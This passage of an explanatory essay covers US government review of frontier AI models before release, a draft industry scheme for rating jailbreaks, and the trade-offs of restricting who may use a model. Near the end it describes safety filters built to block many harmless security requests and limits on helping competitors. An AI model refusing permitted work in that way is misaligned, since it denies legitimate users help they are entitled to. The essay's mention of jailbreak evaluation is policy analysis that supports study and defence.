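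Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since started work on a common way to judge jailbreaks. In their draft, they judge a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could learn it. Measuring the first requires trying the same task on older models, as Anthropic did here. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a test beforehand, they could have run it before cutting off every user.

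### Government review before release

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released the two models, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licences.

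Companies have had less choice in practice than the order suggests. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI agreed to a government request to initially limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that officials had approved. Gold reports that the company said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models.

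On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists audits and third-party evaluations among the accord's commitments, all of them voluntary.

The government's own testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is small. The Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Donors committed about seven times the centre's annual budget to METR in six months. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials will suppress findings the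 industry dislikes, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models and information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without them if the agency missed the deadline. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January.

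Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. The point about clearances is a good one, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require secret knowledge of how such weapons work. But an agency that reviews models in secret tells the public little and has no reason to look for useful abilities, so application builders would have to find those themselves even if review were compulsory.

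### The trade-off in restricted release

When a developer gives a model to only a few organisations, fewer people can misuse it and fewer can discover or check what it does. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would misuse a model, and that a different one in 1,000 works in a trade where it has an ability nobody has noticed. Assume for simplicity that anyone in that trade who gets access will notice the ability and report it:

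| People with access, chosen at random | Expected number who misuse the model | Chance that somebody finds the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

Expanding access from 10,000 people to a million adds almost nothing to the chance of discovery here, because only one person has to find the ability and can then tell everyone. But it multiplies the expected number of misusers by 100. A developer could therefore learn most of what users can teach it from a fairly small group, provided the group is varied. Real users need more attempts than assumed here and often don't report what they find, so the best group size is probably larger.

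Developers do not give access to people at random. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that could fix important software. That was the right choice for defence, but a poor one for learning what the model could do in accounting or medicine. Anthropic could also have given access to a few thousand vetted people from other occupations. Whether that would have been wise depends on how much harm one person could do by misusing the model. The risk may be acceptable if ten of them could each commit fraud, but not if any one of the ten could shut down a power grid.

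Restricting access also makes a developer's claims harder to check. The outside testers who disputed Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview could not run the model themselves. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the announcement "incredible marketing" and compared it to selling bomb shelters after announcing a bomb. Selected outside testers, such as the UK institute, can check such claims without a public release if they are allowed to publish what they find. Restriction can also fail. Transformer cited an April leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect such dangerous abilities.

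Anthropic restricted certain uses of Fable 5 instead of restricting who could use it. When its filters block a request about hacking, they send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. Everyone can explore what Fable 5 does in most other fields. Anthropic deliberately made the filters block many harmless requests too, so security workers outside the approved group may never see what Fable 5 could do for them. An application builder who overlooks the notice could also mistake the older model's limits for Fable 5's.

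Some restrictions have purposes other than safety. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary on the release, considers it reasonable to offer a full model to a few people and a guarded one to everyone else, but objects that Anthropic also reduced Fable 5's ability to help build technology that might compete with its own. A developer can defend a limit on hacking because it protects other people, whereas a limit on helping competitors mainly protects the developer and keeps away some of the people best able to discover what the model can do.
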